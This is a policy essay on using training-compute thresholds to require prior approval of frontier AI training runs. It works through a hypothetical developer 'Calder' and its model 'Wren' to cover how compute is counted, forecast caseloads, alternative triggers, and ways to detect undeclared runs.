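Generating synthetic data (training material written by a model) can add a lot of compute. Suppose that a tenth of Wren's pre-training tokens are synthetic, that Calder kept one sample in ten, and that the model generating them was the same size as Wren. To get 2.6 × 10^12 usable tokens, Calder had to generate 2.6 × 10^13. At two operations per weight per token, that took 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts all of it, including the discarded samples, because Calder could not have picked the best ones without generating the others. Wren's total rises from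 2.03 to 2.55 × 10^26 FLOP. California's definition doesn't mention generating data, so Calder could argue that the total is still 2.03 × 10^26.

The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Calder could therefore remove 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP from its total by publishing the data before training. Its competitors could then use the data too, which is a serious drawback, but a developer just above a threshold might accept that to get below it.

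Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data. A developer can store this data and use it to train many models, much like text written by people. One public data set drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count. Their proposal would be easier to apply than the Commission's rule, but also easier to exploit when a developer uses one large model to generate most of the training data for the next.

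In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose Calder trains a student with 10^11 active parameters on 10^13 tokens, using Wren as the teacher. Adjusting the student's weights takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running Wren over the same tokens takes 2 × 10^25, more than three times as much. The Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but its general rule suggests that running the teacher counts. On that reading, the student's total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Wren's training also counted, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^26.

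The exclusion sensibly limits paperwork. Calder might make dozens of small models from Wren, and it would be odd to require consent for each because of a run that officials had already approved. But a student may learn much of what Wren can do, and the compute used to train the student would then be a poor guide to its abilities. An approval rule aimed at dangerous abilities would have to cover such models another way, for instance by extending the teacher's conditions to its students.

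The same kind of problem arises when one company fine-tunes another's model. If Calder fine-tunes Wren itself, the Commission treats the work as part of the same model's development and adds the compute to Wren's total. Another company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which for Wren would be about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know Wren's total and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. So if Calder keeps Wren's compute secret, companies that build on Wren may face a limit about twenty times lower.

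A limit set as a fraction of the original model's compute also allows total compute to grow in steps. Suppose a model starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and three companies train it further in turn, each adding 30% to the total it received. None of them adds more than a third of the compute already used, yet the final model has been trained with about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If consent depended only on the size of each company's own contribution, none of them would have to apply.

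SB 1047, an earlier California bill, used a fixed amount instead. It would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. SB 53's definition has no comparable figure and adds fine-tuning to the original run, so an afternoon's fine-tuning of Wren produces a model with a total above 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether the person who did the fine-tuning has "trained" a frontier model in the law's sense. That uncertainty is tolerable when the duty is to publish a document, but not when starting without consent is an offence. An approval rule could count all the training behind a model, whoever did it, and require consent only when the new training also exceeds a fixed minimum.

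When models are merged, the same compute could be counted twice. Suppose Calder finishes Wren's pre-training, makes two specialist versions with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training each, and averages their weights. Erben and colleagues would count the shared pre-training once and add the two extra amounts, which gives 1.96 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding up the full training compute of each version would count the pre-training twice and give 3.52 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Calder used. The Commission says only that developers should include the compute behind the merged weights, but a total that counted the same operations twice would be hard to defend.

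The Commission disagrees more with Erben and colleagues about how to count a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models. If a developer combines ten separately trained models of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total under the Commission's rule is at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, plus any further training, because they think combining models adds less ability than the sum suggests. They acknowledge that developers could use their rule to hide compute, and say regulators should reconsider it if that happens. Waiting to see whether it does may be reasonable if developers only have to notify regulators. If they needed prior approval, they would have much more to gain from hiding compute, so the Commission's rule is safer.

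Failed runs matter more for an approval requirement than for most existing laws. Suppose Wren's training goes wrong on day 30 and the engineers go back to a copy of the weights from day 20. The ten days of computation in between, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, contributed nothing to the finished model. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of the total, and the Commission's general rule suggests doing the same. Excluding it makes sense if the total is meant to indicate what the finished model can do.

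But approval before training is partly meant to protect models that nobody has released. If Calder trained a model to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and then abandoned it, there would be no finished model to regulate, yet the company would have had weights worth stealing. An approval rule should therefore count each attempt while it is under way. It can leave out the small experiments that come before a large run, as long as none reaches the threshold.

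The precision of the numbers used in training doesn't change the total under the Commission's rule, but it can cause mistakes. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the operations a chip performs per second. If Calder trained Wren with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers and kept utilisation at 40%, pre-training would take 45 days instead of 90 but still use 1.56 × 10^26 operations. If its staff then mistakenly used the 16-bit speed in the formula, they would report 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that Calder didn't need consent.

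Erben and colleagues defend counting operations equally at every precision, arguing that precision makes only a marginal difference to a model's ability when the number of operations is the same. They suggest an exception for some experimental models with one-bit weights, for which the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. Wren's pre-training would then count as only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy that each operation uses, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations.

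A law should also state whether integer operations count. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so read literally, it would miss a run that used only whole-number arithmetic. California's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations". According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI reports integer operations for some older models, so the case is not purely hypothetical.

Counting more kinds of compute makes more work for developers. To limit this, Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor techniques in detail if these together use less than 20% of the total compute. That would be too generous near a threshold. A run with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of tracked compute and 2 × 10^25 of untracked compute would exceed 10^26, but its developer could report 8.5 × 10^25.

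### Planned compute and actual compute

If Calder needed consent only once Wren's actual total reached 10^26 FLOP, it could train for 57 days before applying. A rule meant to stop unapproved runs from starting must therefore use planned compute. SB 53 already relies on plans to some extent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers developers that have only "initiated the training" of a frontier model. At that point, nobody can tell whether the model will pass 10^26 FLOP without looking at the plan.

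The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total will exceed the threshold.

A developer's estimate of a run's compute gets better as the run approaches, which is awkward for an approval regime. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer typically has an approximate model size and a limit on its chips three to twelve months ahead, a rough plan for the data one to three months ahead, and results from small test runs two to six weeks ahead. It commits its chips and settles the final plan between a few days and two weeks before the start. Erben and colleagues suggest that this final stage should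 trigger notification, although their summary recommends notifying three to four weeks ahead.

That timing works for a notice, because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. If an authority took thirty days to decide and Calder applied ten days before the start, the chips would be idle for twenty days. At Heim and Koessler's price, a day of computation on Wren's chips is worth about $1.2 million, so the delay would waste about $24 million. Applying three months ahead would avoid the delay, but Calder wouldn't yet know how many tokens it would use.

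One solution is to approve a maximum instead of a forecast. In December, Calder could ask for permission to use up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on Wren and settle the details later. Calder can guarantee that it will stay below the maximum because it decides when to stop the chips, but it can't guarantee what the model will be able to do. Developers would be tempted to ask for far more than they need, so the authority should attach stricter conditions to higher maximums.

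A maximum also helps with runs planned just below the threshold. With the Commission's margin of 30%, a run estimated at more than about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP could exceed 10^26. The authority could let the developer of such a run either apply for consent or promise to stop before 10^26 and keep a running count to prove it.

Some runs will need more compute than planned, for good reasons. Suppose Calder plans another model on the same chips, with a total of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and so doesn't apply for approval. On day 40, with the total at 6.9 × 10^25, the model is still improving quickly, and the engineers want to use more data, which would raise the planned total to 1.14 × 10^26. Under the EU's rule, Calder would notify the Commission and continue training. Under an approval rule, it should have to apply as soon as it changes the plan. The run would reach 10^26 on about day 58, so officials would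 have about 18 days to decide. If they hadn't answered by then, Calder would have to save the weights and pause.

A pause is expensive, but training can resume from the saved weights. A fine for exceeding the plan would be a weaker rule if it cost less than waiting, because some developers would pay it. Letting every run exceed its plan by, say, 20% wouldn't help much either, because developers would soon treat 1.2 × 10^26 as the real threshold.

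An honest counting error should be treated differently from a decision to train for longer. If Calder finds that its utilisation was higher than it had measured, so that the true total is 10% above its estimate, it should be able to correct the figure without penalty, and apply for approval if the corrected total will cross the threshold. But if Calder trains the planned model on the planned number of tokens, higher utilisation makes the run finish sooner without adding compute.

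The greater risk is that a developer will deliberately understate the compute it plans to use. It could start without consent, spend most of its budget, and then ask for an extension when a refusal would waste tens of millions of dollars. Officials might find it hard to say no. They could discourage this by judging an extension as they would a new run, ignoring the money already spent. The developer would then bear the cost of a plan that was too low, whether or not the error was deliberate.

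Planned compute is hardest to define when training has no clear end. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move towards continuous updates to their models. Such a model could pass 10^26 FLOP through many small updates, without any single decision to start a large run. They suggest that a developer should notify the authority when it commits to training that will exceed the threshold within a set period. An approval regime could similarly give each model an annual compute allowance. Calder could then update Wren every week without asking each time, but it would need fresh consent before exceeding the allowance.

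## Where should the threshold lie, and how many runs would it catch?

A lower threshold catches more of the runs that might produce a dangerous model, but it also delays more harmless runs while officials review them. A fixed threshold catches more runs every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that 45 to 148 released models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from none at the end of 2024. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reviews, but it may miss some of the most capable models, because training compute has become less reliable since 2024 as a guide to what a model can do.

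### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning start from the world's supply of AI computation, which they assume grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year. This figure is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth they found in training compute from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4, which comes from a more detailed analysis of chip supply and gets three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total supply to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for customers.

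They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute. They draw models at random from each size group until the group's compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times to get a range of results. The median result is 165 models above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81.

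A threshold can also be set relative to the largest run so far. A law covering every run that used at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend.

This number stays level because the total amount of compute cancels out. Suppose the models in the top group use 90% of a year's training compute, the largest run uses 16%, and the average model in the group is 0.4 times the size of the largest. The number of models in the group is then

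0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14

whether the total is 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP. If one company pulled far ahead and its largest run used half of all training compute, the group would shrink to four or five models. If the largest run used only 5%, the group would grow to 45. The steady count therefore depends on AI development becoming neither much more nor much less concentrated, and Kumar and Manning's 90% range is a wide one, from about 6 to 35 models a year.

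The table shows the number of new models each year. For the fixed thresholds, each figure is Kumar and Manning's median total at the end of that year minus their median total at the end of the year before.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run | 15 | 16 | 15 |
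| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest run | 7 | 8 | 8 |

### Checking the forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest run instead of the total supply of compute. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is close to this, at 24. But both forecasts rely on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

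For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the early counts support the forecast. Kumar and Manning's model gives 23 AI models by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. A later Epoch AI list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33, plus 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64. Kumar and Manning also tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range, but this is weaker evidence because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

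Much less data is available for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that level: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

In July 2026, the largest known run in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok-3 used in early 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July. Either the largest runs have stopped growing so fast, or companies have done bigger ones without publishing their size. A legislature that chose a threshold now would have to guess which is true. Requiring companies to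 notify the government of large runs would be an easy way to find out first.

### From models to caseload

The forecasts count released models, but an authority would receive applications for training runs. There could be fewer applications than the forecasts suggest, because developers will train some of the models abroad, where they may not need the authority's consent. But there could also be more, because many runs never lead to a release, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one.

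Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. At Heim and Koessler's price, that would pay for about 64 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Most of it probably went to much smaller jobs, but if a tenth went to unreleased runs of that size, OpenAI alone would have needed to file about six extra applications.

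Suppose Calder's authority receives 68 applications in 2028 at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP: 34 for the models in the table and 34 for runs that lead to no release. A careful review takes five people eight weeks, or 40 reviewer-weeks. Each reviewer has 40 weeks a year for casework after holidays, training and court cases, so the authority needs 68 reviewers. That would be a small office for a national regulator, but the reviewers must be able to question the plans of the richest AI developers, which want to hire the same people.

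Suppose the legislature set the budget in 2026, when the forecast was 17 models, and paid for 17 reviewers. In 2028 they would have 680 reviewer-weeks for 68 applications. If they reviewed 17 thoroughly, 51 developers would still be waiting at the end of the year, and clearing the queue would take three more years even if no new applications arrived. If each waiting developer lost as much from idle chips as Calder would, together they would lose more than $100 million a day. If the reviewers instead divided their time equally, each application would get ten reviewer-weeks, which gives a team of five two weeks instead of eight.

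In two weeks, the team can check that Calder has filed every document and that an auditor has approved its security, but it has little time to test Calder's predictions about the model or commission its own experiments. Refusing also takes longer than approving, because the authority must give reasons that will stand up in court. An overloaded authority will therefore tend to approve every applicant that meets a published list of conditions, even if the law still allows it to refuse.

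The authority could keep some of its discretion by reviewing the largest runs more closely. It could spend 40 reviewer-weeks on each of the eight largest and five on each of the other 60, which would take 620 of its 680 reviewer-weeks.

On 29 August 2026, in the European Union's first use of its AI Act enforcement powers, the Commission's AI Office sent more than 30 companies formal requests about training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One office can send that many requests in a day because the companies do most of the work. Deciding 30 applications to train models would be much harder, because the office would have to review each one.

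Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would add about 14 released models in 2028. Suppose their training runs average 3 × 10^25 FLOP, last 90 days and each lose 30 days to waiting. At Heim and Koessler's price, the idle chips would cost about $7 million per run, or $98 million for the year. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, aimed to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If a typical disaster cost $500 million, these reviews would have to prevent one about every five years to be worth the delay, or one every 500 years if it cost $50 billion. Someone who fears a far worse disaster can therefore reasonably want a much lower threshold, provided that a review before training could prevent it.

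### Does compute still track ability and risk?

Giving most of the reviewers' time to the largest runs makes sense only if those runs are the most dangerous. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. A new danger, such as real help with building a biological weapon, would then probably appear first in an unusually large run. Officials could set the threshold just above the models they have already tested, examine whatever crosses it, and raise it if they find nothing dangerous. This would apply Heim and Koessler's initial filter again to each generation of models. It would also spare small companies the expensive tests they would face if officials had to examine every new model.

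Some of Epoch AI's methods support this view. When a developer does not publish a model's compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores. In a trial on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so ability and compute were closely related among language models of the same period. But Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the relationship may be different for them.

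Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued more specifically in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a fixed threshold gradually extends to small companies as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices followed, a run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $14 million in 2028. Raising the threshold would spare small companies, but Ball points out that developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. By his account, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, and models with 8 billion matched it on key tests within 18 months.

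Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this. If officials examined GPT-4 when it was new, a small model that matches it a year and a half later should hold few surprises. The objection is much stronger when a model outperforms the previous best models without using more compute.

That seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025. GPT-4.5, released that February, was a very large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's models. GPT-5 followed in August and was more capable, but Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's list puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with low precision. The first Transformer article had suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and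 the amount people expected GPT-5 to use. If both of Epoch AI's estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 chosen on that advice to catch GPT-5 would have missed it.

More recent data also suggest that training compute explains less of a model's capability than it did. Between September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and November 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute grew quickly before and after September 2024, so it probably does not explain the whole difference.

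Compute used when people run a model is an even bigger problem for approval before training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, notes that reasoning models do better on many tasks when given more time to think. Calder can say in its application how much compute the training will take, but not how much a customer will use on a hard problem two years later. Dozens of small models can also work on one task in parallel. Each may fall below the threshold even if together they are as dangerous as one large model.

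Transformer proposes counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as the EU already does, or even the compute used to run the model after training. But before training, the authority could only forecast how much the model would be used.

Compute is still a good way to separate the few dozen training runs that might be dangerous from the thousands that almost certainly are not. It is a much worse way to rank those few dozen by danger, so an authority that reserved careful review for the eight largest could easily have approved GPT-5 without it.

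### Triggers other than compute

A test of the finished model would measure danger more directly, but it would come too late to determine who needs consent to start training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a legal duty based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A law could instead base the requirement on tests of the developer's previous model. If tests showed that Wren could carry out serious cyberattacks, Calder would need consent for its next run, whatever its size. Officials could apply this rule before training, but it would not catch a company's first dangerous model. The number of users and a model's effects on the world are even less useful as thresholds, because officials can measure them only after release.

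Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate companies. In their example, the rules apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Officials can check this spending in accounts and budgets before training starts, without deciding whether synthetic data or an abandoned run counts towards a model's compute. Rules for a whole company can also deal with dangers that do not come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing a training method.

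Calder would probably meet this test. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If Calder's $210 million run took a similar share, its total spending on research compute would be between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion, not counting salaries.

MiniMax and Z.ai might not reach the threshold. They spent only $141 million and $216 million on research compute in the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu studied. A company behind the leaders can save money by copying what already works. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous abilities may spread to companies their test does not cover, and that they have no very good answer to this.

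They also expect a spending test to need updating less often, because companies change more slowly than models. The group of leading companies probably does change more slowly, but spending is rising fast. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A $1 billion test could soon cover companies far behind the leaders.

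The main problem with using a spending test in an approval regime is that it determines which developers must apply but not which runs need approval. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with computing power equal to a million H100 chips could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at once, and that OpenAI had more computing power than that at the end of 2025. An authority could not review all those runs, let alone every small update. A spending test on its own is therefore better suited to licensing companies than to approving individual runs.

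A permit law should combine a company test with a compute threshold. The company test would exempt small firms, and a moderate threshold, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, would select runs at the large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss similar combinations, and California already gives its largest developers extra duties based on revenue. A company might try to avoid the company test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating firms under common control as one.

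### Who updates the threshold, and in which direction?

If the largest training run grows fivefold in a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will be only a fiftieth of it a year later. It is less clear whether officials should then raise the threshold, because algorithms are also improving. Epoch AI cites estimates that they become between 1.8 and 5.3 times more efficient each year. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and developers now need that much compute to give a model some dangerous ability. In two years, they would need only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP on the slower estimate and 3.6 × 10^24 on the faster one. The threshold would have to fall to that level to keep catching models with the ability, but it would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to stay at a tenth of the largest run if fivefold yearly growth continued.

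Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the approval. An authority looking for new dangers should raise it as it learns that models of a given size are safe. An authority that already knows an ability is dangerous and wants to stop it spreading has to lower the threshold and handle many more applications, including some from start-ups and universities. That can work for a few years at most, because the amount of compute needed to produce the ability keeps falling, and compute keeps getting cheaper.

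Some thresholds rise automatically as compute gets cheaper. A late version of SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and after two years of 49% annual improvement it would buy about 3.2 × 10^26. The cost condition keeps falling prices from bringing small companies under the rule, but the threshold rises much more slowly than the largest runs have grown, so the caseload would probably still increase.

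A threshold tied to the largest run so far would keep the caseload steadier, but a planned run could stop needing consent because a rival completed a larger one. If the largest run used 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of one-tenth would require Calder to seek consent for its run of 3 × 10^26. If a rival then completed a run of 5 × 10^27, Calder would no longer need consent, although its plan would be no safer. Developers also keep the size of their runs secret, so the authority would have to publish the threshold. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing it for three months at a time, which would at least let developers know which rule applies.

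EU officials can raise or lower the threshold without a new law, as Kumar and Manning note. They can also correct mistakes about individual models. Article 52, as published on the European Commission's website, allows a developer to ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model as a systemic risk.

S. 2938 would leave changes to the threshold to Congress, which is too slow because the largest run could grow 25-fold during one two-year term. But an official who can choose any number, as the secretary in the Sanders–Casar bill reportedly could, might set it low enough to stop almost all large-scale training or high enough to exempt everyone, without a vote in Congress. A law could limit this power by setting a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and requiring the authority to choose a number within it each year and publish its reasons. Developers would also need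 several months' notice of any reduction. Otherwise, Calder could rent chips in January for a run that needs no approval, then learn in February that the run cannot start on 1 March.

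## How would an undeclared or relocated run be detected?

An authority can check a declared run fairly well by comparing the developer's figures with the chip owner's records. Finding an undeclared run is harder, because officials must know where the large clusters of chips are and what each one is doing. Erben and colleagues discuss both problems for the EU, where officials can already demand documents from developers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND-led working paper, divide the work in much the same way for agreements between states. They add that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it, since anyone hiding a run will look for that check. Even perfect training logs would therefore be of little use if a company could hide a whole data centre.

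### Checking a declared total

Suppose Calder wants to train Wren without applying for consent. Pre-training will take 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, but Calder declares 7.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26. The authority asks for Calder's logs, from which officials can estimate the total in two ways, using either the number of chips and their utilisation or the size of the model and the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates as evidence of a breach. That test would expose a careless lie, but Calder needs to understate its total by only a factor of two. If it halves both the utilisation and the number of tokens in its logs, the two estimates will agree.

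Calder can't falsify the cloud company's records so easily. Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips each customer uses and for how long. The records would show that Calder had 50,000 closely connected chips for 90 days, which is strong evidence of a large training run. But they wouldn't show how much of the chips' capacity was used, so they give only an upper limit of 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and Calder's false total is consistent with them if utilisation was 20%. Measurements of the data passing between chips would narrow the range. Erben and colleagues also warn that cloud records are less valuable when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same firm, since one company may then control both the developer's figures and the cloud company's.

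Cloud records are most useful to an approval regime while the run is still under way. The cloud company could alert the authority when a customer has used enough chip time to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range. For Calder's chips, the alert would come on day 39. At their real utilisation of 40%, the run would cross the threshold on about day 58, so officials would have 19 days to ask questions before it did.

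The best way to settle a dispute about utilisation is to repeat part of the training. Developers save copies of the weights during a run, so an official could pick one of Calder's copies at random and have engineers repeat the next hour of training on chips that both sides trust. If the result matches Calder's next saved copy, the log describes computation that took place. The log would also have to show how many tokens the chips processed in that hour, which for Calder would be twice as many as 20% utilisation allows.

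Baker and colleagues consider this kind of check promising but unfinished. Researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool it, and somebody has to build the trusted clusters. Repeating an hour of the logged computation can't reveal computation that Calder left out of its logs. To find that computation, officials must account for all of the chips' time, perhaps by using electricity sensors to check whether the declared work adds up to the total.

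Once a model is on sale, officials can estimate its compute from its test scores. Erben and colleagues suggest doing this in spot checks on models whose reported compute is well below the threshold. It would not help much with Wren, because the average error in Epoch AI's estimates of this kind is larger than the amount of compute Calder misreported. A model kept inside the company has no public scores to base an estimate on.

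### Finding a run that nobody declared

If Calder declares nothing, officials have no figures to check and must look for the chips instead. Erben and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is to make cloud companies find out who rents more than a set amount of compute, who ultimately owns each of those customers, and what the chips are for. Banks do similar checks to prevent money laundering, and President Biden's revoked order would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers training highly capable models. These checks show who rents chips, but a customer can lie about its purpose or divide its work among several cloud companies. The checks also miss developers that own their data centres.

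The other way is to map the large clusters. Officials can start with company announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. They can then require owners to report their clusters and chip sellers to report large sales. Chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. But the records must be very accurate. If sellers report that 400,000 chips entered a country and data centres there declare 385,000, the missing 15,000 are less than 4% of the total, but at 40% utilisation they could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. Some may be broken, in storage or resold abroad, so officials need records of each chip's location until its owner scraps it.

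Electricity use can help find a cluster that its owner hasn't reported. If each of Wren's 50,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses about 70 megawatts. A power company would notice a customer of that size, and satellite images would probably show the building and its cooling equipment. But a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,200 such chips, which would draw less than 5 megawatts, and many ordinary industrial sites use that much. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Using both makes sense because power use can expose a site with more chips than its owner has declared.

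Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and see how the machines are connected. A visit proves what was there that day but gives little evidence of what the chips did last month, and inspectors can only visit sites they know about.

An undeclared run may be hardest to detect inside a large, known data centre. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips there running models for its customers and secretly uses a tenth of them for a run like Wren's. The chip count would be correct and the site's power use would look normal, so only records of the work itself would reveal the training. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of equipment that could produce such records: security features inside the chips, which would log what the chips do, and network devices, which would compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. *International Security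 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifiable records from such chips could show how much compute and data each run used, and how many parameters. Officials could then check that every publicly available model came from a recorded run. This wouldn't cover data centres without the special chips, or models that developers don't release.

Much of this equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent. Some current chips have relevant security features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect the existing versions could be hacked.

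Officials can already use employees as a source. A large run needs many engineers, and some of them will know that the authority hasn't approved it. If each person who knew had an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95% with 100 people and 46% with 20. In reality the chances are not independent, because colleagues often share loyalties or fears, and a company can choose people it trusts for a secret project. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest extending a reporting programme to the staff of cloud companies, who may notice an unusual workload before any official.

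The evidence will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose that officials respond in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site, and only later demanding that a cluster pause. They wrote mainly about governments determined to hide violations. A national authority has an easier job with a company on its own territory, because courts can order searches and make staff testify under oath. For a company like Calder, customer records, chip records and reports from employees would probably make a large secret run very risky, even without new hardware.

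### A licence for data centres

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would put much of this work on the owners of the chips. It proposes one licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, another for building applications on licensed models, and a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres with a speed above 10^17 FLOP/s. To keep a compute licence, a company would have to track its hardware and check its customers. The authority could then hear about Calder's run from either Calder or the company that rents it the chips. A cloud company that helped hide the run would risk losing the licence it needs for all its other business.

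The trigger of 10^17 FLOP/s is very low, equal to the top speed of about 100 chips like Calder's. Running constantly at that speed, a site would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years and two months, to perform 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation it would need almost eight years, and the chips would be obsolete by then.

| Top speed of the site (FLOP/s) | Chips like Calder's | Time to 10^25 FLOP at top speed | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
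|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (ControlAI) | 100 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 116 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10^20 (Biden's order) | 100,000 | 28 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

ControlAI's trigger would therefore cover many sites that could not break the training rule on their own. The reporting trigger in Biden's order had the opposite weakness, because a site at half the trigger speed could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about two months without having to report its existence.

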